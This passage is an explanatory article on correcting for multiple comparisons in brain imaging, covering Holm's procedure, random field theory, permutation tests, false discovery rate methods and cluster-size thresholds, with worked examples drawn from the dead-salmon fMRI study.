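Holm's procedure keeps the FWER at or below α even though it relaxes the cutoff after each rejection. Suppose that m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true and that the procedure wrongly rejects one of them. Before the first such mistake, it has rejected only false null hypotheses, of which there are m − m₀, so at least m₀ hypotheses remain and the cutoff is at most α/m₀. A mistake therefore requires at least one of the m₀ true null hypotheses to have a p-value at or below α/m₀. By the union bound, the probability of that is at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α. This proof doesn't require independence either.

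Holm's procedure rejects everything that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni. In a brain scan, however, the gain is tiny. If 100 of the salmon's 8,064 voxels had already passed, the next cutoff would be 0.05/7,964, only 1.3% higher than the Bonferroni cutoff. Yosef Hochberg's variant starts from the largest p-value and can reject more than Holm's, but it is not valid for every kind of correlation. It also rejects two of the ten hypotheses here. Nichols and Hayasaka (2003) included such refinements in their review, *Controlling the familywise error rate in functional neuroimaging*, because later theory had extended them to correlated data. None of these refinements measures how strongly the voxels in a particular scan are correlated, and ignoring that correlation is the main reason Bonferroni loses power.

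### Too strict for smooth images

*Thresholding with random field theory*, a later version of Brett's tutorial, gives a simple demonstration using an image of 128 × 128 pixels, each an independent random number from a standard normal distribution. For these 16,384 tests, the Bonferroni cutoff is 4.52. The tutorial then divides the image into squares of 8 × 8 pixels, replaces all 64 values in each square with their average, and rescales the averages to a standard deviation of 1. The image still has 16,384 pixels but contains only 256 independent values, for which a cutoff of 3.55 is enough. An analyst who kept the cutoff of 4.52 would have an FWER of about 0.0008 instead of 0.05 and would miss many real effects.

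The number of voxels is also partly arbitrary. If an analyst resamples a scan from 3 mm voxels to 2 mm voxels, the same measurements yield 3.4 times as many tests. The Bonferroni correction becomes stricter even though the scan contains no more noise.

In a smoothed brain image, correlation fades gradually with distance, so the analyst has no separate squares to count and needs another way to find how high the largest noise value tends to be.

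### Random field theory

Worsley, Evans and colleagues (1992), in *A Three-Dimensional Statistical Analysis for CBF Activation Studies in Human Brain*, calculated the threshold for test statistics from the volume and smoothness of the image. Their method treats the map of test statistics as a random field, meaning noise that varies continuously through space, and calculates how often its highest peak should exceed a given level. They developed it for positron emission tomography (PET), which measures blood flow with a radioactive tracer, and fMRI software later adopted it.

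The calculation begins with the image's smoothness, usually measured as the full width at half maximum (FWHM), the distance across a smoothing curve at half its peak height. The salmon team's filter had an FWHM of 8 mm. The final image is usually smoother than the filter alone would make it, because the scanner and earlier processing steps also blur the data. Software therefore estimates smoothness from the residuals, the part of the signal that the regression does not explain. Poldrack and colleagues ask researchers to report this estimate, where the software gives one, and the number of voxels.

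The next step expresses the search volume in resolution elements, or resels. A resel is a block whose sides equal the FWHM in each direction. For a search volume V,

R = V / (FWHMₓ × FWHMᵧ × FWHM_z)

In a real scan in *Thresholding with random field theory*, the brain filled 44,532 voxels and the FWHM was about four voxels in each direction. One resel contained 67 voxels, so the brain held 664 resels, or 593 after the software allowed for its shape. Dividing the same brain into smaller voxels would leave the number of resels essentially unchanged.

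A resel resembles an independent test but is not one. In the averaged image described above, a peak had to fill one of 256 fixed squares. A continuously smoothed image with the same FWHM also has 256 resels, but a peak can form anywhere, including across the border between two resels. With the Bonferroni cutoff for 256 tests, about a quarter of such images would contain at least one false peak.

The third step is to count the peaks where the statistic exceeds a threshold t. The Euler characteristic of the region above the threshold is roughly the number of separate blobs minus the number of holes through them, so it is 1 for a solid ball and 0 for a doughnut. At a low threshold, the region resembles a sponge, and holes can outnumber blobs. As the threshold rises, the holes disappear and the blobs shrink to isolated peaks, so at a high threshold the Euler characteristic almost always equals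 the number of blobs.

Worsley and colleagues used the Euler characteristic because its average has an exact formula, whereas they knew of no simple one for the average number of peaks. In three dimensions, for noise that follows a normal distribution at every point, the average is

E(t) = R × (4 ln 2)^(3/2) × (2π)^(−2) × (t² − 1) × e^(−t²/2)

The factor (4 ln 2)^(3/2) comes from converting the smoothness of the noise into steepness. If the FWHM in one direction is F, the slope of the noise in that direction has a variance of 4 ln 2/F². Rougher noise has steeper slopes and more peaks in the same volume.

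The average leads to a threshold in much the same way as the union bound did. A false positive occurs when there is at least one blob, and the probability of at least one blob cannot exceed the average number of blobs. At a high threshold, blobs are so rare that two hardly ever appear together, and the two quantities are almost equal:

FWER ≈ E(t)

The threshold is the t at which E(t) equals 0.05. The constants multiply to 0.117, so for a volume of 500 resels, E(t) = 58.5 × (t² − 1) × e^(−t²/2). At t = 3.09, the usual uncorrected threshold of 0.001, E(t) is 4.2, so a scan of pure noise would show about four false blobs on average. At t = 4, it is 0.29. At t = 4.47, it is 58.5 × 18.98 × 0.0000458, or 0.051, close to the target. Worsley and colleagues give 4.47 as the threshold for 500 resels.

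#### What the theory assumes

This threshold depends on several assumptions about the noise. The statistic must follow its theoretical distribution at every voxel, even in the extreme tail. Worsley and colleagues warn that averaging over subjects makes the middle of the distribution nearly normal but may leave the tails wrong. The normal formula also fails when few measurements are available to estimate the noise. According to MRC CBU, in one analysis with ten degrees of freedom (roughly the number of independent measurements left for that estimate), the highest peak's corrected p-value rose from 0.068 in older software to 0.280 in the next version, mostly because the new version used the proper formula for t statistics.

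The 1992 formula also assumes equal smoothness throughout the volume, though later versions of the theory relaxed this. The search volume must be large compared with a resel. Worsley and colleagues found the approximation satisfactory when it gave a p-value below 0.1 and there were more than 30 resels. For a small region, the analyst needs a longer formula that includes the region's shape. The 1992 formula also fails at low thresholds, giving a negative probability for thresholds between −1 and 1.

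Finally, the image must be smooth relative to the size of its voxels, because the theory describes a continuous landscape but the scanner samples it only on a grid. On a coarse grid, the highest points of the landscape fall between the voxels, so the theory corrects for peaks that cannot appear in the data. For the salmon's 8,064 voxels, the Bonferroni cutoff on the normal scale is 4.37. The formula above would give a stricter cutoff of 4.65 if the FWHM were two voxels, and a looser one of 4.11 if it were four. The two methods give the same cutoff at about 2.9 voxels. Because both limit the FWER, an analyst may calculate both cutoffs and use the lower one.

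### Shuffling the data and keeping the maximum

Random field theory uses a formula to describe how the noise behaves, whereas a permutation test estimates this from the data by rearranging them in ways that would make no difference if there were no effect. Ronald Fisher and E. J. G. Pitman developed the idea in the 1930s, long before computers made it practical. In *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging*, Nichols and Holmes (2002) explained to brain imagers how to apply it to a whole map of voxels.

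Suppose 12 volunteers look at photographs and rest, and the analyst has one image per person showing the difference in signal between the two conditions. If the photographs have no effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The analyst can therefore reverse the sign of a person's entire image without changing what the noise typically looks like. The test runs as follows:

1. Calculate the t statistic at every voxel from the real images.
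2. For each volunteer, toss a coin and, on tails, reverse the sign of the whole image.
3. Recalculate t at every voxel and record only the largest value on the map.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, to get B maxima.
5. For each voxel, count the maxima that equal or exceed its real t. Its corrected p-value is (1 + that count)/(B + 1).
6. Declare the voxel significant if this p-value is at most 0.05.

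If B is 999 and 12 of the maxima are at least as large as a voxel's t, that voxel's corrected p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.013. To compare two groups, such as patients and controls, the analyst shuffles the group labels instead of reversing signs.

Recording the maximum controls the FWER because a map contains at least one false positive exactly when its largest noise value passes the cutoff. If there is no effect anywhere, the maximum of the real map is another draw from the process that produced the B shuffled maxima. It is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values, so it lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. If some voxels really respond, they can only raise the shuffled maxima, and therefore the cutoff. The FWER is then still controlled among the voxels that do not respond, which is called strong control.

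The method also adapts to correlation between voxels without requiring the analyst to measure it or count resels. Each coin toss flips the sign of all of a person's voxel values together, so neighbouring voxels stay as similar in the shuffled maps as in the real one. If all the voxels were identical, the maximum would equal the value at any single voxel, and the cutoff would be the ordinary one for a single test. If the voxels were independent, the maxima would be much higher and the cutoff would be close to Bonferroni's. The cutoff for a smoothed brain image falls between these two.

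#### What may be shuffled

Shuffling is valid only if the data are exchangeable under the null hypothesis. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) defines this as rearranging the errors without changing their joint distribution. The errors need not be normally distributed. Sign reversal requires errors that are independent between people and symmetric around zero.

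The volumes of a single scan usually fail this requirement because noise carries over from one volume to the next. Shuffling the salmon's 140 volumes would break up that pattern, so the shuffled scans would no longer resemble the real noise. Researchers have developed special methods for such data, but they normally use permutation to shuffle people rather than the volumes within a scan.

Other influences on the data also complicate shuffling. Suppose a researcher wants to compare men and women while allowing for age. Even if sex makes no difference, a 70-year-old's brain may differ from a 20-year-old's, so their images are not interchangeable. In simulations by Winkler and colleagues, the Freedman–Lane procedure gave some of the best results. It fits a model containing only age, shuffles what that model leaves unexplained, adds the age effect back and runs the full regression. Because the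 age effect is an estimate, the procedure controls error only approximately.

The statistic should also be on a comparable scale across the brain, which is why they advise against using raw regression coefficients. With raw coefficients, most of the maxima would come from the noisiest regions, and a modest but reliable response in a less noisy region would rarely exceed them.

#### The smallest possible p-value

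With B shuffles, no p-value can be below 1/(B + 1). The limit is 0.001 with 999 shuffles, and with fewer than 19 no result can reach 0.05. The limit exists because the real arrangement is one of those that the null hypothesis treats as equally likely, and its statistic equals the observed one, so the count in the numerator is always at least 1. Leaving the real arrangement out would allow a p-value of zero, which would mean that chance could not have produced the result, and no finite number of shuffles can establish that.

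Because of this limit, recording the maximum greatly reduces the number of shuffles needed. An analyst who instead ran a separate permutation test at each of the salmon's 8,064 voxels and applied Bonferroni would need p-values as low as 0.05/8,064, which takes at least 161,279 shuffles. With the maximum, a few thousand are enough. Han, Glenn and Dawson (2019) used 5,000 in *Evaluating Alternative Correction Methods for Multiple Comparison in Functional Neuroimaging Research*. With 5,000 shuffles, a true p-value of 0.05 is estimated with a standard error of about 0.003.

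The number of volunteers also limits how small a p-value can be, and more computing cannot remove this limit. Four volunteers allow only 2⁴ = 16 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the study cannot produce a significant result at 0.05 however strong the effect is. Five volunteers allow 32 patterns and a smallest p-value of 0.031, and twelve allow 4,096 patterns and a smallest p-value of about 0.0002.

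### Choosing between the methods

The practical difference between Bonferroni and random field theory depends on how smooth the image is. The table gives cutoffs for an FWER of 0.05 in three images. The smaller noise image comes from slides in the University of Liège's *Introduction à la statistique médicale*. The cutoffs for the brain scan, the one with 593 resels, are t values with 115 degrees of freedom.

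| Image | Bonferroni | Random field theory |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, 128 × 128 pixels, FWHM 8 pixels | 4.52 | 4.05 |
| Noise, 100 × 100 pixels, FWHM 10 pixels | 4.42 | 3.8 |
| Brain scan, 44,532 voxels, FWHM about 4 voxels | 4.98 | 4.81 |

In the larger noise image, a pixel with a real signal averaging 4.5 would pass the Bonferroni cutoff 49% of the time and the random field cutoff 67% of the time. The random field cutoff is lower but still strict enough, since *Thresholding with random field theory* reports at least one false positive in 4.9% of 1,000 simulated images. A permutation test on similar images should give nearly the same cutoff because it estimates the distribution of the same maximum. The pixel would pass an uncorrected threshold of 0.001 about 92% of the time, so even the random field correction reduces power considerably.

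The gain is smaller in the brain scan, but it still changes whether one peak is significant at the 0.05 level. That peak had a t-value of 4.89 and a corrected p-value of 0.037 under random field theory. With the Bonferroni correction, the p-value would be about 0.074.

Permutation's advantage is clearest in small groups. For the 44,532 voxels of that scan, Bonferroni requires a p-value of about one in a million. In a study of 12 volunteers, this corresponds to a t of about 9. The calculation assumes that the theoretical distribution is accurate at that extreme, which data from 12 people cannot check. According to *Evaluation of Second-Level Inference in fMRI Analysis*, fMRI researchers have no widespread tradition of checking such assumptions. Permutation replaces them with a weaker one, exchangeability.

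Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, nevertheless defend random field theory. They argue that a test based on a known distribution is at least as powerful as one that does not use it, gives the same answer every time and requires far less computing. They add that exchangeability is hard to satisfy in data with serial correlation. The argument about power holds only if the distribution is correct, and concerns the choice of test statistic more than the cutoff. Both methods can use the same t statistic, and where the random field cutoff is too strict, as it can be in a rough image, permutation will detect more. Nichols and Holmes report that the two methods give similar results when the assumptions of both hold. An analyst can also make a permutation test repeatable by saving the random sequence.

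Computing time used to be a serious obstacle to permutation tests. Eklund, Andersson and Knutsson (2011), in *Fast Random Permutation Tests Enable Objective Evaluation of Methods*, put the time at hours to days for one person's scan and used graphics processors to shorten it. By 2014, Winkler and colleagues considered fast, cheap computing widely available and saw inflexibility with complex experimental designs as the main remaining limitation.

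Tests on real scans support both approaches for the height of single voxels, with a complication for permutation tests of a single group. Eklund and other colleagues analysed scans of people resting in the scanner as if they had been doing a task. Flandin and Friston read the results as showing acceptable family-wise control for random field tests of peak height; the results for cluster size differed. *Cluster failure revisited* reports that permutation produced the intended error rate in every comparison of two groups, but not in tests of one group against zero. It traces the problem to artefacts such as those from breathing and heartbeat. If an artefact lines up with the imaginary task in most volunteers, their differences are no longer equally likely to be positive and negative, so reversing the signs is invalid. Comparing two groups largely cancels out the shared artefact. Flandin and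 Friston blame the design of the check, which gave every volunteer the same imaginary task timing. In their view, the scans contained a real, shared signal, so the null hypothesis was false. Ordinary one-group studies have the same ambiguity, because a permutation test can show that a signal is consistent across people but not whether it came from neurons.

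## Methods that limit the share of findings that are false

A family-wise correction guards against even one false positive, which is more protection than many researchers need. In the earlier example of 1,000 voxels, 86% of those that passed were false positives. If a laboratory tests 10,000 genes for a link with a disease, 100 of the genes have a real link, and each test has 80% power at a threshold of 0.05, about 80 real links and 495 false positives will pass. The false share is again 86%.

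If 2,000 of the links were real, the same threshold would give about 1,600 true findings and 400 false ones, and only 20% of the list would be false. The laboratory does not know how many links are real, so it cannot work out the false share from the threshold alone.

The Bonferroni correction would remove almost all the false leads, but also nearly all the real ones. If the tests are one-sided and the statistics follow a normal distribution, only about 3 of the 100 real links would pass.

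### The expected share and the actual share

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the share of false findings instead of the chance of any. Let R be the number of significant results in a study and V the number of chance hits among them. The actual share of false findings is V/R, which counts as zero when R is zero. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of that share, meaning its average over many repetitions of the study:

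FDR = E(V/R)

The researcher can count the significant results (R) but not how many of them are false (V), so nobody knows the actual share of false findings in a particular study. No useful procedure can keep that share below 5% in every study, because if every null hypothesis is true, a single significant result makes it 100%.

The FDR is an average over all studies, and a study that finds nothing counts as having a zero share of false findings. Suppose 100 laboratories look for effects that do not exist, each with an FDR of 0.05. About 95 find nothing, and about five report only false findings. The average share is about 5%, but every finding available to publish is false. Bennett and colleagues explain an FDR of 0.05 as meaning that at most 5% of the detected results are expected to be false positives. That is true on average over all studies, but it may not hold for published studies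 if those that find nothing are left out.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The procedure needs only the p-values and a chosen limit, q:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank i the cutoff i × q/m.
3. Start with the largest p-value and move towards the smallest until one is at or below its cutoff.
4. Declare that test significant, along with every test that has a smaller p-value. If no p-value meets its cutoff, declare nothing significant.

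The table shows the results of applying this method, with q = 0.05, to the same ten p-values used to illustrate Bonferroni and Holm. The fourth column gives 10 × p/i, an estimate of the share of findings that would be false if the list ended at rank i.

| Rank | p-value | Cutoff | Estimated false share | Meets its own cutoff | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 1.0% | Yes | Yes |
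| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.010 | 2.7% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 5.3% | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 4.8% | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 4.2% | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.030 | 6.7% | No | No |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.035 | 12.9% | No | No |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.040 | 37.5% | No | No |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 55.6% | No | No |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.050 | 80.0% | No | No |

The procedure rejects five null hypotheses, whereas Bonferroni rejects one and Holm rejects two. It rejects the third hypothesis even though that hypothesis's p-value is above its cutoff.

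Suppose a researcher declares every p-value up to some threshold t significant. Chance produces at most m × t hits on average, so if R results pass, m × t/R is a cautious estimate of the false share. Benjamini and Hochberg prove that their procedure picks the longest list for which this estimate is no higher than q. A list ending at rank 3 has an estimated false share of 10 × 0.016/3, or 5.3%, which is too high. Extending it to rank 5 raises the expected number of chance hits only from 0.16 to 0.21, so the estimate falls to 4.2%. The third result belongs on the longer list because the evidence for it is stronger than for the fourth and fifth.

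Statisticians call this a step-up procedure because it starts with the smallest test statistic, which has the largest p-value, and moves up. Holm's procedure starts with the largest statistic and stops at the first p-value that fails to meet its threshold.

#### Why the limit holds

For independent tests, a short argument shows that the FDR stays within q. Every chance hit adds 1/R to the share V/R, so it is enough to find the average contribution of one true null hypothesis. Replace its p-value with zero, run the procedure again, and let r be the number of significant results. This r depends only on the other p-values. The hypothesis passes in the real data exactly when its own p-value is at or below rq/m, and in that case the real list also contains r results. A true null hypothesis has a p-value that low with probability rq/m. When it does, it adds 1/r to the share. Its average contribution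 is therefore (rq/m) × (1/r) = q/m, whatever r happens to be. If m₀ of the null hypotheses are true,

FDR = m₀ × q/m ≤ q

#### How much power it gains

The gain over Bonferroni depends on how many effects are real. The next table gives approximate average numbers of true and false findings for the 10,000 genes, with the same effect strength as before.

| Real links | Uncorrected, 0.05 | Bonferroni, 0.05 | Benjamini–Hochberg, 0.05 |
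|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 true, 495 false | 3 true, almost none false | 7 true, fewer than 1 false |
| 2,000 | 1,600 true, 400 false | 53 true, almost none false | 910 true, 38 false |

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still misses 93% of real links when they are rare, but when they are common, it finds about 17 times as many as Bonferroni. Benjamini and Hochberg saw the same pattern on a smaller scale in their simulations. With 32 tests and a real effect in each, average power rose from 0.42 under Bonferroni to 0.65 under their procedure. With four tests, two of them with real effects, it rose only from 0.62 to 0.70.

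### Why the salmon's map was empty

When no effect is real, every significant result is a chance hit, so V/R is 1 if there are any significant results and 0 if there are none. The average of V/R, which is the FDR, therefore equals the probability of at least one chance hit, which is the family-wise error rate. An FDR limit of 0.05 should thus produce no significant results in at least 95% of dead-salmon scans, provided the p-values are accurate.

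For 16 of the salmon's 8,064 voxels to pass at an FDR limit of 0.05, the sixteenth smallest p-value would have needed to be at most 16 × 0.05/8,064, or about 0.0001, which is a tenth of the uncorrected threshold. No voxels passed even at a limit of 0.25. If the correction covered all 8,064 voxels, the smallest p-value must therefore have been above 0.00003 and the sixteenth smallest above 0.0005.

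This protection weakens once some effects are real. If a living volunteer's scan has 1,000 significant voxels at an FDR of 0.05, about 50 of them may be chance hits, and a map with none would be unusual. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the family-wise error rate only weakly, meaning only when no effects are real.

### Tests that depend on one another

The proof above requires independent tests, but tests on neighbouring voxels are not independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, proved that the same procedure also controls the false discovery rate under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a higher statistic in a test whose null hypothesis is true must never make high statistics in other tests less likely. One-sided tests on normally distributed statistics meet this condition if no statistic from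 a true null hypothesis is negatively correlated with any other. Smoothing tends to produce positive correlations, and Winkler, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power*, consider the condition to be typical of brain imaging.

For any other kind of dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli replace q with

q / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

This version is always valid but has less power. For the ten p-values in the table, the sum is 2.93 and the first two cutoffs fall to 0.0017 and 0.0034. Only the smallest p-value passes, so the correction rejects fewer hypotheses than Holm's procedure, even though Holm's gives a stronger guarantee. For 8,064 voxels, the sum is about 9.6, and the cutoffs for the first nine ranks are stricter than Bonferroni's.

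When tests are positively dependent, the average share of false findings stays within the limit, but the share in any one study is harder to predict. Winkler and colleagues simulated studies of 2,000 tests, a quarter of them with real effects, and repeated each simulation 2,000 times. The average share of false findings was 3.8% for independent tests and 3.9% for tests with a correlation of 0.25. The confidence interval around the average was several times wider for the correlated tests, because the share varied much more from one simulated study to the next. The share of false findings in a single smooth brain scan, where nearby tests are correlated, could therefore be far from the average.

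### q-values

A yes-or-no list doesn't show how close each result came to the cutoff. Storey and Tibshirani (2003), in *Statistical significance for genomewide studies*, gave each test a q-value, which is roughly the lowest FDR limit at which that test would make the list. A simple way to calculate it is to take the smallest estimated share in the first table at that test's rank or any later rank. The estimated share is 5.3% at rank 3 but 4.2% at rank 5, so the third test's q-value by this calculation is 0.042.

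Storey's method also estimates what fraction of the null hypotheses are true and multiplies each q-value by that fraction. The p-values of true null hypotheses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas real effects mostly produce small ones. Counting the p-values above 0.5 and doubling the count therefore gives a rough estimate of the number of true null hypotheses. In the example with 2,000 real links, the estimate would be about 8,000 out of 10,000, which lowers every q-value by a fifth. With 100 real links, the reduction would be about 1%.

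Winkler and colleagues recommend another method based on the same idea, which Benjamini, Krieger and Yekutieli published in 2006. It relaxes cutoffs as evidence for real effects accumulates. In simulations where half of the tests had real effects, it raised power from 76.4% to 85.3%.

A q-value of 0.05 means that about 5% of the list down to that result is expected to be false. The chance that the result itself is false is usually higher, because the stronger findings above it lower the average. In the example with 2,000 real links, about 4% of the list is false, but a gene that only just makes the list has about a 12% chance of being a false lead.

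### A guarantee for the whole list

Genovese, Lazar and Nichols introduced these methods to neuroscience in 2002 in *Thresholding of statistical maps in functional neuroimaging using the false discovery rate*, arguing that standard corrections such as Bonferroni tend to be too insensitive for brain maps. Imagers adopted the FDR widely, but they often want to know where in the brain an effect lies, and the FDR limit applies to the list of findings as a whole, not to any one location.

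Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated their procedure with a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. One family of 15 comparisons covered deaths, bleeding and other events after treatment. Mortality was lower with one of the treatments (p = 0.0095). The Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of 0.0033 or less, which only three other comparisons met, one on allergic reactions and two on bleeding. Mortality had the fourth smallest p-value, for which the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff is 0.0133, so it passes under their procedure. Benjamini and Hochberg concluded that the claim about mortality had adequate support.

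But the mortality result passed only because the other three did. If allergic reactions and bleeding had shown no difference, 0.0095 would have been the smallest p-value, and its cutoff would have been 0.0033. No result would then have passed, although the evidence about deaths would have been the same. The guarantee applies on average to the list of four findings and does not cover the claim about deaths alone, which matters most to patients.

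The same thing can happen in a brain scan. Suppose one voxel in the frontal lobe has a p-value of 0.001 in a search of 8,064 voxels. If that is the smallest p-value, its cutoff is 0.000006. If the task also includes a flashing checkerboard that strongly activates 200 voxels in the visual cortex, the frontal voxel has rank 201 and a cutoff of 0.00125, so it passes. A researcher can then report frontal activity only because the checkerboard activated the visual cortex.

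Winkler and colleagues showed that a limit on the overall share of false findings can fail badly among findings in one direction, which matters when researchers interpret the direction of effects. In one simulation, a quarter of the 2,000 tests had a positive effect and none had a negative one. The standard procedure on two-sided p-values kept the overall share of false findings at 3.8%. Among negative findings, the average share was 99.6%, because all of them were false and almost every simulated study had at least one.

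That is an extreme case, because one direction had no real effects. When 10% of the tests had positive effects and 40% had negative ones, the false share among positive findings was 6.0%, only slightly over the limit. Researchers cannot tell from the significant results alone which situation they are in. Family-wise control avoids the problem because a list with no false positives has none in any part of it.

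Running the procedure separately on positive and negative results limits the share of false findings in each direction, but it creates two families of tests. When there were no real effects, this raised the chance of at least one false finding to 9.1%. Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend a method by Benjamini and Bogomolov. The researcher divides the tests into S groups, such as directions or anatomical regions, and screens each group for a significant result. The researcher then runs an FDR procedure within each of the G groups that contain one, at a limit of q × G/S. This controls the average share of false findings across the selected groups, but not the share in each group.

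Winkler and colleagues found that the extra stage can reduce power, although they write that it does not. When all the real effects were positive, power fell from 77.6% to 65.7%, because the limit is halved when only one of the two groups survives. Power did not fall when there were real effects in both directions.

### Voxels or regions

Brain imagers may want to know which regions respond, and a valid limit on the share of false voxels does not limit the share of false regions. *False discovery rate revisited* (Chumbley and Friston, 2009) gives the example of a map with 100 significant voxels. Ninety-five form one region that does respond, and the other five are chance hits in separate parts of the brain. 5% of the voxels are false, but a paper that lists activated regions would report six, and five of those (83%) would be false.

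They tested the problem on simulated images of 128 × 128 voxels with one square of real signal. After smoothing the images, they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a false discovery rate limit of 0.05. In one run, it found 1,017 voxels in four clusters, only one of which was real. Over many runs with squares of different sizes, the average share of false clusters ranged from 46% to 89%.

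Chumbley and Friston also reported that 20% to 50% of the significant voxels were false, but this figure is much less convincing. They counted a voxel as true only if it lay inside the original square, although smoothing had spread real signal beyond its edges. In the run with 1,017 voxels, 931 belonged to the real cluster, so only 8% lay elsewhere. Most of the supposedly false voxels formed a rim around the square. They acknowledge that their count of true discoveries is too low, but argue that the difficulty of drawing the boundary supports their case. A smoothed signal fades with distance but never quite reaches zero, so the null hypothesis is strictly false at every voxel. They see an activation as a feature of the whole image, like a mountain in a landscape, and think it is a mistake to call a single voxel activated.

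Taken literally, that argument also rules out the false voxels that the Bonferroni correction guards against. The example of the six regions does not depend on it, because a table of regions needs a limit on false regions whether or not individual voxels can be false.

Their remedy is to apply the procedure to features of the map. The analyst chooses a height threshold in advance, calculates a p-value for the size of each cluster above it, and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to those p-values. In a scan of one person listening to words, the voxel method found eleven regions in one slice and the cluster method found six. The five regions that only the voxel method found were each one to three voxels.

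Chumbley, Worsley and colleagues (2010), in *Topological FDR for neuroimaging*, extended the idea to the heights of peaks. In their simulations, the voxel method found the most peaks but placed them less accurately. The peak method was almost as accurate as a family-wise correction and found more peaks, provided the initial height threshold was not too high. The imaging software SPM8 reported these peak and cluster rates by default, according to a laboratory's wiki page, also titled *SPM8*.

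Winkler and colleagues still defend the FDR for voxels as valid and powerful when researchers make claims only about the whole set of tests, or divide the brain into regions beforehand and use the two-stage method. These restrictions address the objection about location but only part of the objection about units, because even within a chosen region the method counts voxels rather than separate activations. Chumbley and Friston accept the ordinary procedure when each test is meaningful by itself, such as a test of one gene or one candidate drug. With a smoothed brain map, researchers can reasonably use the FDR for voxels to choose locations for a follow-up study, but not to claim that most of the separate patches on the map are real.

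## Cluster thresholds and why some corrections failed

To claim that separate patches on a brain map are real, a researcher needs to test the patches rather than single voxels. Cluster inference tests connected groups of voxels by size, so a broad, weak response can be significant even if none of its voxels would survive correction alone. In 2016, when cluster inference was the most common correction in fMRI, three researchers reported that one widely used setting could produce false clusters in more than half of analyses.

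### From voxels to clusters

The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a cluster-defining threshold, usually a p-value of 0.01 or 0.001 for each voxel, and discard every voxel that fails it. This threshold makes no allowance for the number of tests.
2. Join the remaining voxels that touch one another into clusters, and count the voxels in each.
3. Find the size that the largest cluster exceeds in only 5% of scans of pure noise, and keep only the clusters above that size.

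The size cutoff provides all the protection against chance, and analysts can set it in several ways. In a permutation test, they record the largest cluster in each shuffled map instead of the largest t value. The software package AFNI simulates smooth noise and measures its clusters. The packages SPM and FSL use random field theory.

The theoretical calculation starts from the shape of a noise peak. Near its top, a smooth peak falls off with the square of the distance from the centre. If the peak rises a height h above the threshold, the region above the threshold has a radius proportional to √h and a volume proportional to h^(3/2). For high thresholds, h approximately follows an exponential distribution, which gives

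P(a noise cluster has at least k voxels) ≈ e^(−βk^(2/3)), where β = (1.33 / average cluster size)^(2/3)

The average cluster size is the expected number of voxels above the threshold divided by the expected number of clusters.

A brain of 32,000 voxels with a smoothness of four voxels in each direction contains 500 resels. At a threshold of 0.001, 32 voxels pass by chance, in about 4.2 clusters averaging 7.6 voxels. To keep the family-wise error rate at 0.05, the analyst must ignore clusters smaller than about 53 voxels. At a threshold of 0.01, noise forms about 17 clusters averaging 19 voxels, and the cutoff rises to about 196 voxels. If the theory is right, both settings give the same protection. The 0.01 threshold suits faint, extensive responses, while the 0.001 threshold can detect smaller regions.

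#### What a significant cluster means

The null hypothesis for a cluster is that none of its voxels responds. Rejecting it supports the claim that at least one voxel responds, but not that every voxel or any particular voxel does. Suppose a significant cluster of 600 voxels covers part of the amygdala, a small structure involved in emotion, and much of the cortex beside it. The researcher cannot conclude from the cluster test that the amygdala responded, even if the highest t-value lies there. A larger cluster is stronger evidence that some voxel in it responds, but it gives less information about the location of the response.

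Smoothing blurs the location further. In *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* (2014), Stelzer, Lohmann and colleagues calculated that after smoothing with a filter two voxels wide, more than 90% of the signal in a voxel comes from its neighbours. Two nearby responses can merge into one that peaks where neither occurred. Signal can also spread into white matter or fluid, so many of the voxels that appear active may lie just outside the tissue that responded.

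### Ten voxels as a fixed rule

Many researchers skipped the calculation and used a fixed minimum cluster size, such as ten voxels at p < 0.005. But a big cluster is more likely to form by chance in a larger search. The next table shows the formula's results for brains with the same smoothness as before, assuming that false clusters arise independently.

| Voxels searched | Size cutoff needed at 0.001 | Chance of a false cluster, p < 0.001 and ten voxels | Chance of a false cluster, p < 0.005 and ten voxels |
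|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 40 voxels | 37% | 87% |
| 32,000 | 53 voxels | 63% | 99% |
| 45,000 | 59 voxels | 75% | more than 99% |

These are figures for idealised noise, but the last column agrees with the simulation by Vul and colleagues that the salmon paper cited.

Smoothness matters even more than the number of voxels. If the 32,000 voxels had a smoothness of two voxels instead of four, the chance of a false cluster at p < 0.001 with a ten-voxel minimum would fall from 63% to about 10%. The chance falls because noise forms smaller clusters in rougher images, which makes a ten-voxel cluster unusual rather than ordinary.

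#### The case for a lenient threshold

Matthew Lieberman and William Cunningham defended the lenient rule in 2009. Yeung (2024) explains in *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* that they worried researchers who guarded too carefully against false positives would detect only the strongest effects. They argued that later studies and meta-analyses can expose a false positive, but an effect that is never reported can't be combined with other evidence. They therefore recommended p < 0.005 with a minimum of ten or twenty voxels to balance the risks of false positives and missed effects.

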